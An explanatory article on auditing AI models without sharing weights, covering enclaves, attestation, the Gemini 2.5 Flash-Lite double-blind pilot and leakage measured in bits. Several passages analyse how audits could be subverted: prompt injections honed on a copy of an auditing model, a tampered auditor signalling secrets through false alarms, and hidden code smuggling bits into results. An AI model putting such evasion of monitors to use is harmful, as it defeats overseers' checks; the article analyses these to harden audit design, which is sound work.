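# What AI audits reveal about a model when the auditor never sees its weights

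## How an audit can test a model without seeing its weights

An AI audit is a test of an AI model by someone other than the company that built it. Government institutes, non-profit groups and specialist firms run these tests to find out what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. Regulators have begun to expect such tests. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access, but *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) points out that the code does not define what access is appropriate.

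A model's developer has good reason to be careful about who gets access to its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards or pass it on. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

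If the auditor instead sends its test to the developer, the developer can train its next model on the questions, on purpose or by accident. A high score may then show only that the model has memorised the answers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models it examined. They know of no frontier developer that has given an outside evaluator a readable copy of a model's weights so that the evaluator could keep its questions secret.

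The developer has a secret, and the auditor may have one too. A competing company, another state or a dishonest auditor would gain from the developer's secrets. Two arrangements let an audit go ahead despite this. In one, the model and the test run inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side can look into. In the other, called structured access, the model stays on the developer's machines and the auditor sends it questions through a controlled interface. Both arrangements keep the weights from the auditor but still let out some information about the model.

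### Inside an enclave

On an ordinary rented server, the software that divides the machine among its customers can also read what they have in memory. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, prevents the machine's operator from reading that memory. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer".

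The processor first isolates the enclave by blocking other programs, including the host machine's operating system, from reading the enclave's part of memory. Someone with physical access and the right equipment could still tap the wires to the separate chips that hold most of the computer's memory. The processor therefore encrypts data before sending them to memory and decrypts them only when a calculation needs them, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. The chip uses a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. An operator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. However, Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the operator can still see which parts of memory the processor reads and when.

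The wrong program inside an enclave could copy the weights to an outside server without breaking any encryption. Enclaves therefore come with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software the enclave is running. The manufacturer burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of each layer of software, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program, and signs the result. The developer and the auditor each check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect. Trask, Messing and colleagues stress that this comparison means little unless somebody can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same fingerprint. Otherwise the check shows that the enclave is running some fixed program, without showing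 what the program does.

Once both parties are satisfied, the developer uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the test through encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. The test runs only when both have approved the code. The enclave then releases the agreed output to the party or parties named in the agreement and shuts down. Google DeepMind and outside evaluators have tried this on a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

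Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) put the usual slowdown from running a model in NVIDIA's protected mode at 5–7%. They write for Tinfoil, a company that provides enclaves and so has an interest in a low figure, but they also report a larger one. When the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, together with a tool that copies out the model's internal activity, protected mode slowed the work by about a third. Protected mode encrypts traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips, which slows it, and the tool greatly increases that traffic.

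Trust is harder to establish, because the two parties must believe that the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer will not collude against them, and that nobody can break the chip. Researchers have found several hardware attacks on enclaves, although RAND's guide repeats one vendor's description of them as tamper-proof. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider enclaves as a way for states to test each other's models and warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

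### What an enclave does not protect

Even if the hardware works perfectly, an enclave's output can reveal something about the secret data inside. In a puzzle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing what they own. Each could send a bank balance to an enclave that outputs only the name of the richer one. If the first has $5 million and the answer is the second, the first learns that the second has more than $5 million. If the first can repeat the comparison with false balances, halving the remaining range each time, twenty runs are enough to pick out one figure among a million.

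Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, distinguish input privacy, which hides data from those who carry out the computation, from output privacy, which stops the recipient of the result from working back to the data. They list secure enclaves among the tools for input privacy. In an audit, an enclave protects the weights and the questions that go in, but it does not itself limit what the agreed output reveals. If the developer and the auditor approve code that releases every answer the model gave, the enclave will release them all with a valid attestation. Any limit on the output therefore has to be part of the program. *Auditor in a Box*, a post on the forum LessWrong that presents a working prototype, also explains that the hardware guarantees the agreed program runs faithfully, whichever program that is.

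### Structured access

Outside evaluators more often work without an enclave, through an interface that the developer controls. Shevlane (2022) introduced the term "structured access" for a general way of releasing AI systems, in which a developer lets people use a model without giving them a file they could copy. OpenAI did this early on with GPT-3, letting approved users send prompts over the internet to a model on the company's servers. Shevlane was mainly concerned with misuse by customers, but also suggested that academics could study a private model's inner workings through this kind of access.

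Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access that an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole system and retrain it.

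Charnock and colleagues want auditors to have more access than they usually get, because an auditor who sees only a model's answers can miss a dangerous ability. They acknowledge that more access brings risks, since an auditor may be able to work out details of the model's size and architecture from log-probabilities alone. They think technical safeguards, contracts and methods from other industries can probably control such risks.

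Structured access keeps the model's weights secret but not the auditor's questions, which arrive on the developer's servers in readable form. The auditor must rely on a contract, or a promise not to keep logs, to prevent anyone from training on them. Pour Demain's design combines structured access with an enclave. The auditor gets a limited view of the model's internals inside the enclave, where the questions stay private, and controls at the exit restrict and record what leaves.

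### What a rival could want

Apart from the weights, a rival might want three things from an audit: a measure of how capable the model is, knowledge of how the developer built it, and outputs that could be used to copy its skills. The term "capability information" covers all three, but it helps to distinguish them because a safeguard against one may do nothing to protect another.

Test scores and known failures show how capable a model is. An audit exists to produce them, so the developer cannot withhold them all. A score may matter little between companies once the model is on sale, but it could matter a great deal between states. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose tamper-proof hardware that would let one state prove to another that a model stays below a given score, without sharing details of the model or its behaviour.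 This would protect the model's design, but the other state would still learn roughly how capable the model is, which may be what its intelligence services want to know.

Knowledge of how the developer built the model includes its architecture, size, training data and development methods. Even the size of the weights or of the code that serves the model can be highly sensitive, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma.

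A rival can copy a model's skills without access to its weights or design by collecting the model's answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models through ordinary queries.

Hurel and colleagues rate these dangers by type of access. They rate the risk that a rival learns enough to build a similar model as high for access to training data, medium for access to evaluation results, and low for plain querying. For plain querying, they rate the risk of outright model theft, including distillation, as medium. The ratings, which they call indicative, draw on three workshops and on consultations, with 39 experts in all. These ratings are informed opinion about where to look and do not measure how much any actual audit has leaked.

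### The routes out

An audit reveals information about a model most obviously through its verdict, the result it releases, such as a pass, a fail or a score. The choice of test suite, the set of questions or tasks given to the model, can also be informative. An auditor has little reason to give an expert-level hacking exercise to a model that cannot complete a beginner's one, so knowing that the harder test was run suggests what somebody thought the model might be able to do, whatever the result.

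A transcript, the full record of the prompts and the model's replies, reveals much more than an aggregate result. It shows the model's abilities and can serve as training data for a copy. Schnabl and colleagues propose a design that releases a single aggregate result from the audit, but they concede that a user who later queries the model inside an enclave might still extract the model through prompts.

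The last risk is side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing or memory traffic. The UN's handbook on privacy-preserving computation (2023) counts protection against them as part of input privacy, which fails if the host can derive the data from these signals, even if it cannot read the data directly. Some precautions are simple. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an enclave that answers questions about private files. The paper suggests holding back every answer for a fixed time, such as twenty minutes, so that the delay reveals nothing. Precautions are harder to find when a company rents out the machines, because it knows how many graphics chips the audit needed and hence roughly the largest model that could have fitted on them.

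The party at the end of each route depends on the arrangement. The host in the table is whoever operates the machine, which under structured access is usually the developer or its cloud provider.

| Route | Auditor | Public | Host of the machine | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Receives it, unless the agreement gives it to the developer alone | Only if someone publishes it | Same as the public, if the enclave works | Anything public, plus anything the auditor passes on |
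| Choice of test suite | Knows it already | Often its name, from a published report | Running time and volume of data; the questions too if there is no enclave | Same as the public, unless the auditor talks |
| Answers and transcripts | All replies under structured access; in an enclave, only what the agreed output includes | Any excerpts that the auditor prints | Everything if there is no enclave; nothing readable if there is a working one | Everything the auditor has, if the auditor is dishonest or careless |
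| Side channels | Timing of replies to its own queries | Usually nothing | Memory access patterns, timing, network traffic | Whatever the host sees, if the rival is the host or has broken into its systems |

### Measuring a verdict in bits

Comparing routes as different as a pass mark and a thousand pages of transcript takes a common unit. The bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. More generally, an outcome that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising outcome carries more than an expected one. The average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, is the entropy of the verdict:

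H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

The entropy of a verdict with n possible values is highest when all n are equally likely, and it then equals log₂(n) bits. A pass-or-fail verdict therefore carries at most 1 bit of information on average, and a verdict with four possible values carries at most 2 bits.

Most pass/fail verdicts carry less than 1 bit on average, because people already expect one result more than the other. Suppose everyone gave the model a 90% chance of passing. A pass then carries log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and a fail carries log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.3, or about 0.47 bits. A fail can exceed 1 bit because the limit of log₂(n) bits for n possible results applies to the average, not to each result. A developer worried about a bad surprise should look at both the average and the figure for a fail.

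The number of bits a verdict conveys also depends on what the recipient already knows. A rival that considers both results equally likely learns one bit, while a developer that has already run the same test privately and is sure of the result learns nothing.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which seeing a verdict reduces uncertainty about a particular secret. It can never exceed the verdict's entropy. The amount depends on the secret. A pass on a hacking test, for example, might reveal something about the model's skill at hacking but almost nothing about how many layers the network has.

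Limits of this kind add up over repeated questions. Rowstron's system allows about 40 questions per session and four possible replies (true, false, unsure or error), so a session can leak at most 40 × 2 = 80 bits. The system inspects code and documents, but the same calculation applies to a model. Schnabl and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model with each weight stored in about 4 bits, roughly 32 billion bits in total. At 80 bits a session, leaking all those weights would take about 400 million sessions. A transcript has a much higher limit. If a model picks each token from 100,000 possibilities, one 500-token answer could carry up to about 8,300 bits. Real text is far more predictable, and a useful imitation needs far less information than an exact copy of the weights, so neither figure measures how hard copying would be in practice.

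The number of bits an audit releases also doesn't show how sensitive the information is. The prototype in *Auditor in a Box* uses a language model as the auditor inside the enclave, and a fixed filter at the exit can limit its output to one bit per run. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that even one bit could leak a secret if one side had secretly tampered with the auditing model. The model could raise a false alarm whenever it found that the company was using a certain training technique, and otherwise report no problem. An accomplice who knew what the alarm meant could then learn from that single bit whether the auditor had found the technique.

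## The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that two outside evaluators had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave. Neither evaluator received the model's weights, and Google did not see their questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call this arrangement "double-blind", a term borrowed from medicine, where neither patients nor doctors in a trial know who is taking the real drug.

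Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had been on sale for a year. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) introduced it as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, at 40 cents per million output tokens. Anyone could therefore already query it, which limits how much the audit could leak.

The two evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, supplied AVERI's questions. OpenMined, another nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the open-source software the parties used to submit their code and approve each other's.

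### The machine and the questions

AVERI's test ran on one Google Cloud virtual machine. Intel's enclave technology protected the machine's main memory, and one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip in protected mode ran the model.

AVERI took its questions from AILuminate, a benchmark of how models respond to requests for harmful help. It used prompts from a reserve, kept by MLCommons, that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers had written them under strict non-disclosure terms, and most members of the working groups that defined the hazards never saw them. The Singapore institute used its own private set, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The published accounts give much less detail about that run.

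A rival could work out an upper limit on the model's size from the published set-up, without seeing any of the model's answers. The H100 had 80 gigabytes of memory, which would hold at most about 40 billion weights if Google stored each one in two bytes, a common format, or about 80 billion at one byte each. The true limits are somewhat lower because the chip must also hold its working data. This inference would fail if the server kept part of the model in main memory. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* had already described the training data in broad terms and named the type of chip used for training.

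### From mock model to result

Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps. The developer first gathers the weights and the inference code, which runs the model. The auditor gathers its prompts and grading code. One of them then rents the enclave, gaining the power to switch it off but no other privilege. Both request the enclave's attestation and check it.

The auditor now has to write code for a model it cannot see. To make this possible, the developer can upload a mock, a fake model that accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output but contains nothing from the real model. The auditor downloads the mock and tests its code on it. The auditor can also provide mock questions to show the developer their format. A mock does reveal the format of what it replaces, such as whether the model returns log-probabilities with its answers. If the model has a standard interface,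 the developer can just name that interface, and the auditor learns almost nothing from this step.

Next, each side uploads its real assets and code. The enclave sends each side the other's code, with any redactions, to approve or reject. Once both approve, the enclave runs the code and releases the result.

For Trask and colleagues, the slow part was the human work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code. *Cove*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is meant to reduce repeated work. It lets developers and auditors assemble an audit from reusable parts, so that a new combination of parties does not need a new protocol. In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to work with OpenMined on research into confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*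 (2026).

### Who saw what

Trask and colleagues describe the output in two ways. In their diagram of the method, the enclave sends the evaluator aggregate metrics, such as the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer. In their account of the experiment, AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff graded them. Grading required reading the answers, so AVERI had the answers themselves as well as an overall result. The diagram may show the general design and the experiment a departure from it, but how much AVERI learned depends on what happened in the experiment.

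MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's own report on the pilot, adds that AVERI alone decrypted and graded its run. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few numbers, but nobody published a score. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses in either run.

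| Party | Weights and model code | Prompts | Answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owned both | Saw neither set | Saw none | Received AVERI's confidential report; no published account of one from Singapore |
| AVERI | No weights; could not inspect all the code | Held the AILuminate prompts for its run | Decrypted and read them | Graded the answers itself |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | No weights | Held its own set | No published account of how it handled them | Not published |
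| MLCommons | No reported access | Supplied AVERI's prompts | No reported access | No reported access |
| OpenMined | No reported access | No reported access | No reported access | No reported access |
| Public | The hardware used, and so a rough limit on size | The topics only | None | None |

All of these entries rest on what the participants themselves have said, since no outsider has checked the pilot.

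A total can carry far less information than the answers it summarizes. Suppose an audit uses 1,000 prompts and grades each answer as harmful or not. The total number of harmful answers can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits. A list showing which prompts drew harmful answers could carry up to 1,000 bits. If each answer is 500 tokens long, its upper limit is about 8,300 bits, so the full set of answers could carry up to about 8.3 million. Anyone who has the answers can work out the list and the total, but nobody can reconstruct the answers from the total.

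AVERI probably learned little about the model from this test that it could not have learned elsewhere. If the version in the enclave matched the one on sale, AVERI could have bought answers from Google's public service, and so could a rival who wanted to train a copy on them. The same procedure would reveal much more about an unreleased model, because the auditor might leave with the first record of its abilities outside the company. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to matter most for cybersecurity and for government bodies. An answer in a cybersecurity test may be a working attack on software, which would make the transcript itself sensitive.

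AVERI perhaps did not need to see the answers. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that AILuminate normally uses specialised AI models to decide which responses break its guidelines. If those models had run inside the enclave, only the total would have had to leave it. But the parties would have had to approve more code, the grading models would have needed their own memory, and AVERI could not have noticed grading errors. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues more generally that an evaluation works only if the evaluator has enough access to the system and enough information about it.

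Once the answers left the enclave, its hardware could no longer control what happened to them. Google had to rely on AVERI's honesty and security, and on whatever the two had agreed in writing.

### Reading the other side's code

An attestation identifies the program in an enclave, but someone still has to read the program to find out what it does. If the developer and the auditor read each other's programs, each can learn the other's secrets even when the weights and prompts stay hidden. A model's inference code shows its architecture, including how many layers it has and how they connect, and any methods the developer has found for running it quickly. Grading code can show what the auditor counts as dangerous.

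Trask and colleagues propose redaction as the solution. Even a secret model's code consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that are available in open-source libraries like PyTorch. The secret is how the developer has combined them. The developer can therefore black out the sensitive passages, while a tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code calls only operations on an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The auditor can then approve code it has not fully read, because the hidden parts cannot send the auditor's questions to the developer. The auditor may redact its own grading code under the same rule.

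The list of permitted operations might also reveal something about the model's architecture. If it includes an operation that only one kind of architecture uses, the auditor can guess that the model has that architecture. A longer list reveals less, but the parties then have to check more operations for hidden ways to leak information.

Google did not fully meet this standard in the pilot. Gemini's code used Google's own versions of some operations, and replacing them all with open-source ones would have been too large a job. As a result, according to the technical report, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knowingly accepted that it could neither read some of the code that handled its secret prompts nor have a tool check it. This kept Google's design at least as secret as redaction would have, but AVERI bore the risk from the unchecked code.

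The attestation could not make up for the missing review, because a matching fingerprint reveals little about a program whose source code is secret. The enclave's operating system had a related weakness. Google publishes the system's source code, and outsiders have validated its build process, but each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce the fingerprint.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer from whom AVERI was hiding its questions, so AVERI depended partly on Google for protection against Google. Google did not have to rely on AVERI to protect its weights, because they never left Google's cloud.

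Even so, AVERI's prompts were safer than they would have been under ordinary structured access. Google could have taken them from the enclave only by planting code beforehand or subverting its own attestation service, and discovery would have ruined a project meant to build trust in its scores. No published account suggests that it did either. This would be much less reassuring in an audit between hostile states.

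An auditor who has to accept code without reading it could at least look for leaks afterwards. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Similarly, a benchmark's owner could include a few questions about invented facts and later check whether the developer's new models answered them correctly. This would detect some leaks, but only after the benchmark's questions had lost their value.

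### Information hidden in an approved result

Blocking network calls closes the unapproved routes out of the enclave, but the approved result still has to leave, and hidden code may be able to put information into it. Trask and colleagues say that hidden code must not write data anywhere from which the data would leave the enclave. Taken literally, that rule would exclude any hidden code that contributes to the result. They do not discuss this problem, and nobody has reported testing it on their software, so this argument is an inference from the published design.

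The danger of such a channel depends on who receives the results. Google's inference code handled AVERI's prompts, but the answers went only to AVERI. If the code had hidden a prompt inside an answer, AVERI would have received its own prompt back. The danger would be greater if Google also received the score automatically. Its code could then make the model give a recognisable number of harmful answers whenever a certain topic came up, and Google would learn from the score that the topic was in the test.

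A dishonest auditor would have an easier method. Suppose that its grading code is partly redacted and that the agreed result is the share of 1,000 prompts that get harmful answers, written to six decimal places. That share needs only three decimal places, as in 0.073. The hidden code could calculate something else about the model from its answers and write it in the last three digits. Those digits can take 1,000 values, so each run could carry about 10 extra bits. The tool that checks the redactions would find nothing wrong, because the code does only ordinary arithmetic.

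The developer can limit the damage by requiring the program's last step to stay readable and to force the result into a fixed form, such as a whole number from 0 to 1,000. Each run can then release at most about 10 bits, whatever the hidden code does. Even those bits could be a prearranged signal, so a developer with a very sensitive secret might refuse redacted grading code altogether.

None of this made much difference in AVERI's run, because AVERI took the full answers out anyway. It would matter in an audit where only a total was supposed to be released.

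### The forerunner of 2024

OpenMined had tried a similar procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this rehearsal, which used public substitutes for both sides' secrets. The participants used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

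The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation. Microsoft, the host, was neither the developer nor the auditor, which avoided the conflict of roles that Google had in 2026. Anthropic and the institute each ran a server with the real asset and a mock of it. A researcher studied the mocks, wrote the evaluation and submitted it with rules for its inputs, outputs and execution. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then ran it, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

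With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent nearly all the rest writing, discussing and approving a computation on five rows of data. The participants also said the process showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something like the padlock that web browsers use to mark a secure connection.

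The researcher could see the model's full architecture. This did no harm with GPT-2, whose design is public, but the same procedure would have revealed a secret model's design even while hiding its weights. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues hoped to fix this with deferred execution, in which the researcher writes instructions without seeing the model's internals and the enclave later carries them out on the real model. Two years later, the report on the Gemini pilot still listed hiding the architecture in this way as future work.

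Neither pilot showed that an auditor can fully check the code of a proprietary model without learning its design. Both sides could review all the code in 2024, but the model was public, and AVERI could not review all the code when the model was secret in 2026. The Gemini test also used only one graphics chip. Larger models need many chips working together, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak proprietary information, a risk related to attacks by the machine's host.

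### What neither pilot measured

Neither pilot measured how much the released results revealed about the model. The 2024 team looked at whether the participants trusted the system, how much staff time it took and how long the approvals lasted. GPT-2 was already public, so that pilot's results could not reveal anything secret about it. The 2026 team set out to show that two organisations could protect real assets in this way, and did not report any attempt to infer anything about Gemini from the released results.

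Researchers could test how much the audit added to what outsiders could already find out. One group would receive AVERI's transcripts, another would receive only ordinary access to the public model, and both would predict how Gemini would score on other tests. If the first group predicted better, the difference would measure what the audit had added. For an unreleased model, the second group would have no access at all, so the difference would probably be much larger.

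The published accounts give too little information to calculate even a rough upper limit in bits. They omit the number of prompts and the length of the answers, and AVERI's report to Google is confidential.

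## Audits that may answer only yes or no

An audit can fix the size of its output in advance, instead of releasing whole answers as AVERI's run of the Gemini pilot did. The smallest useful output is a yes or a no. *Auditor in a Box* describes a design in which a language model in an enclave reads one side's private data and answers questions that both sides have approved.

Anyone can download the auditing model's weights, so each side can test a copy before trusting the model with secrets. But a dishonest company can also use its copy to perfect a prompt injection, text in the data that makes the model ignore its instructions. The post suggests that the enclave choose at random among several open models, since an injection that works on one may not work on the others.

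### The plan and the filter

Before anything runs, the two sides write and sign a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. Some steps are ordinary Python code, which both sides approve word for word. Others are instructions to a named model, with written rules for it to follow. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a workshop paper on the same protocol, requires both sides to sign again for any change in scope.

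The post's worked example is about monitoring rather than auditing. A user of OpenBrain, an imaginary AI company, uploads a batch of her chat messages, and OpenBrain may ask only what share of them are about work. The model first checks that OpenBrain's question fits the agreed policy, and nothing else runs if it does not. The model then sorts the messages. Next, a fixed program scans the result for personal data and withholds counts for very small groups. A final check compares the result with the policy, and OpenBrain sees only the totals.

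The filter at the exit matters most for secrecy. A clever prompt may mislead a language model, but the filter can be a few lines of ordinary code that always treat the same input the same way. If the code accepts only a 0 or a 1, at most one bit leaves in each run, even if the model has gone wrong. This limit doesn't cover information carried by the answer's timing, and it assumes that every run produces an answer. If a run can also end in an error, the recipient can tell three outcomes apart, which can carry up to log₂(3), or about 1.6, bits. In Rowstron's system, "error" is one of four possible replies.

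The post also describes how a company could undergo such an audit regularly. An evaluator from a body such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, would spend time inside the company and work out which questions are worth asking, such as whether the company trains its models on their own written reasoning. The evaluator would turn this question into an automatic check that releases, for example, one bit a week. The evaluator would have to come back from time to time to confirm that the check still reads the company's real training systems, because a clean answer about one system shows nothing about another. The evaluator would learn far more than one bit while inside the company, so the limit applies only between visits.

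So far the guarantee is mainly theoretical. The prototype runs example plans in a real enclave, but anyone can sign in as both parties and see both sets of data, and no attacker has seriously tried to break it.

### How single answers add up

A weekly yes-or-no answer provides at most 52 bits of information a year. The total would usually be lower because most answers would be predictable. If the check has a 2% chance of raising an alarm in any week, each answer provides about 0.14 bits on average, or about 7 bits a year.

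The pattern of answers can still reveal information. If a company answers "no" for thirty weeks and then "yes", the recipient learns in which week it adopted a technique. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs, and warns that a series of very limited compliance reports could reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. The risk is greater when an analyst combines the reports with data on power consumption, satellite images and hiring. Daley wants the designers of such systems to test how much information the systems leak under repeated queries.

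An auditor who may choose the questions can extract information much faster by halving the range of possible answers each time, as in the millionaires' puzzle. Suppose a model scores 68.3 out of 100 on a hacking test and the audit reveals only whether the score reaches a given threshold. The auditor asks about 50 (yes), then 75 (no), then 62.5 (yes), and so on. Ten answers narrow the range to about 0.1 points (100/1,024), which effectively reveals the score. Rowstron describes the same attack on private files, with questions such as whether the first bit of a secret key is 1. The auditor can recover the whole key with one question per bit.

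This calculation assumes the score has no noise. A real model may score slightly differently each time, and an auditing model's verdicts also vary. Rowstron ran an audit of 21 research codebases twice, the second time with the wrong paper attached to each. Three of the questions, such as whether the code looked complete, did not depend on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers to them changed. Most of the changes seemed to be in borderline cases. Such noise slows a threshold search near the true score, but an auditor who is allowed to repeat a question can take the majority answer.

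A well-informed auditor needs even fewer answers. When Rowstron's system audited its own code, the model asking the questions had a draft of the paper. After ten questions, whose answers carried at most 20 bits, it concluded that the files contained a running time of 3,386 seconds. That number was already in the paper, so the model only needed to confirm it. A rival with a good guess about how a developer built its model would also only need to confirm it.

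### Appeals and the public ledger

An auditing model will sometimes raise a false alarm, so *Auditor in a Box* gives the accused party a period to appeal. That party can correct the data, such as a typing error that set off the alarm, and have the enclave repeat the check. It can also propose another question whose answer would clear it. In the post's example, the model flags a mention of a public figure, and the answer to a second question shows that the name belongs to an internal product. Both kinds of appeal run inside the enclave under signed instructions. *Auditor in a Box* argues that appeals limit the harm from false alarms enough for the parties to choose a more sensitive model, which would miss fewer real violations.

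A dishonest party could use appeals to experiment, submitting small changes until one no longer triggers the alarm. The design therefore includes a public ledger that anyone can read and nobody can edit. It records rejected questions and every appeal, with its outcome. When an appeal succeeds, a language model in the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." A long run of failed appeals would suggest cheating, since an honest company would need only an occasional correction.

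All of these are further outputs that the one-bit filter does not count. For each weekly check, a reader of the ledger can distinguish at least five outcomes: no alarm, an alarm without an appeal, a successful appeal, a failed appeal and a rejected question. Five outcomes can carry up to 2.3 bits. Four words of summary from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry up to about 53 bits, slightly more than a year of weekly one-bit answers. Real summaries would be much more predictable, but a language model writes them after seeing the private data, and everybody can read them, including competitors that had no part in the audit. The appeal about the product name would also reveal that the company has an internal product named after a public figure.

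Replacing the summary with one of eight fixed codes would lower its limit to 3 bits. The number of appeals would also need a limit.

An alarm between hostile states could lead to much larger disclosures. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for agreements between rivals, notes that a failed check could mean cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray. The checks deter nobody if a cheat can always blame a malfunction, and the agreement collapses if the other side treats each malfunction as a violation. The draft proposes that the parties agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, to follow until they know the cause. A state that could set off false alarms could then use them to obtain those disclosures.

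### A false alarm as a signal

The post's design assumes that both sides can examine the auditing model. A secret model would be harder to fool, because nobody could practise on a copy, but the other side would have to trust a model it had never seen. The reader who warned that a false alarm could tell an accomplice about a company's training technique was considering this secret version. The company would win its appeal, but only after the accomplice had received the signal. The filter cannot prevent this, because a false alarm and a real one produce the same bit.

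The reader thought this might be acceptable because only a few bits would leak. As a remedy, the reader suggested that five companies from five countries each supply a model, and that the enclave pass on an alarm only if at least three of the models agreed.

A single tampered model could then no longer raise an alarm by itself, but it could decide the vote when some of the honest models made a mistake. Suppose each of the four honest models wrongly votes for an alarm in 10% of runs, independently of the others. If the tampered model votes for an alarm whenever it finds the technique, an alarm then needs only two honest models to err, which happens in about 5.2% of runs. If it finds nothing and votes against, three must err, which happens in about 0.4%. An accomplice who thought both cases equally likely would learn about 0.02 bits about the technique from each run, instead of 1. Over a year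 of weekly runs on fresh data, though, a company that used the technique would face two or three false alarms, and one that didn't would probably face none. The vote therefore makes the leak much slower but doesn't stop it. More accurate models would slow it further, although models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, which would weaken the protection.

Whether it is acceptable for an audit to disclose a few bits depends on what they reveal. A single bit confirming that a developer's secret technique works at scale could save a rival months of experiments. If the developer has already published a model's score, disclosing ten bits that place it within 0.1 points gives the rival no new information.

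### How weapons inspectors hide a measurement

Nuclear weapons inspectors have faced a similar problem for more than fifty years. A state required by treaty to dismantle warheads could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. An inspector who looked inside a warhead could recognise a fake, but would also learn the design of a real one. Past treaties mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers instead. New START, the last such agreement between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. No state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of another's warheads under a treaty.

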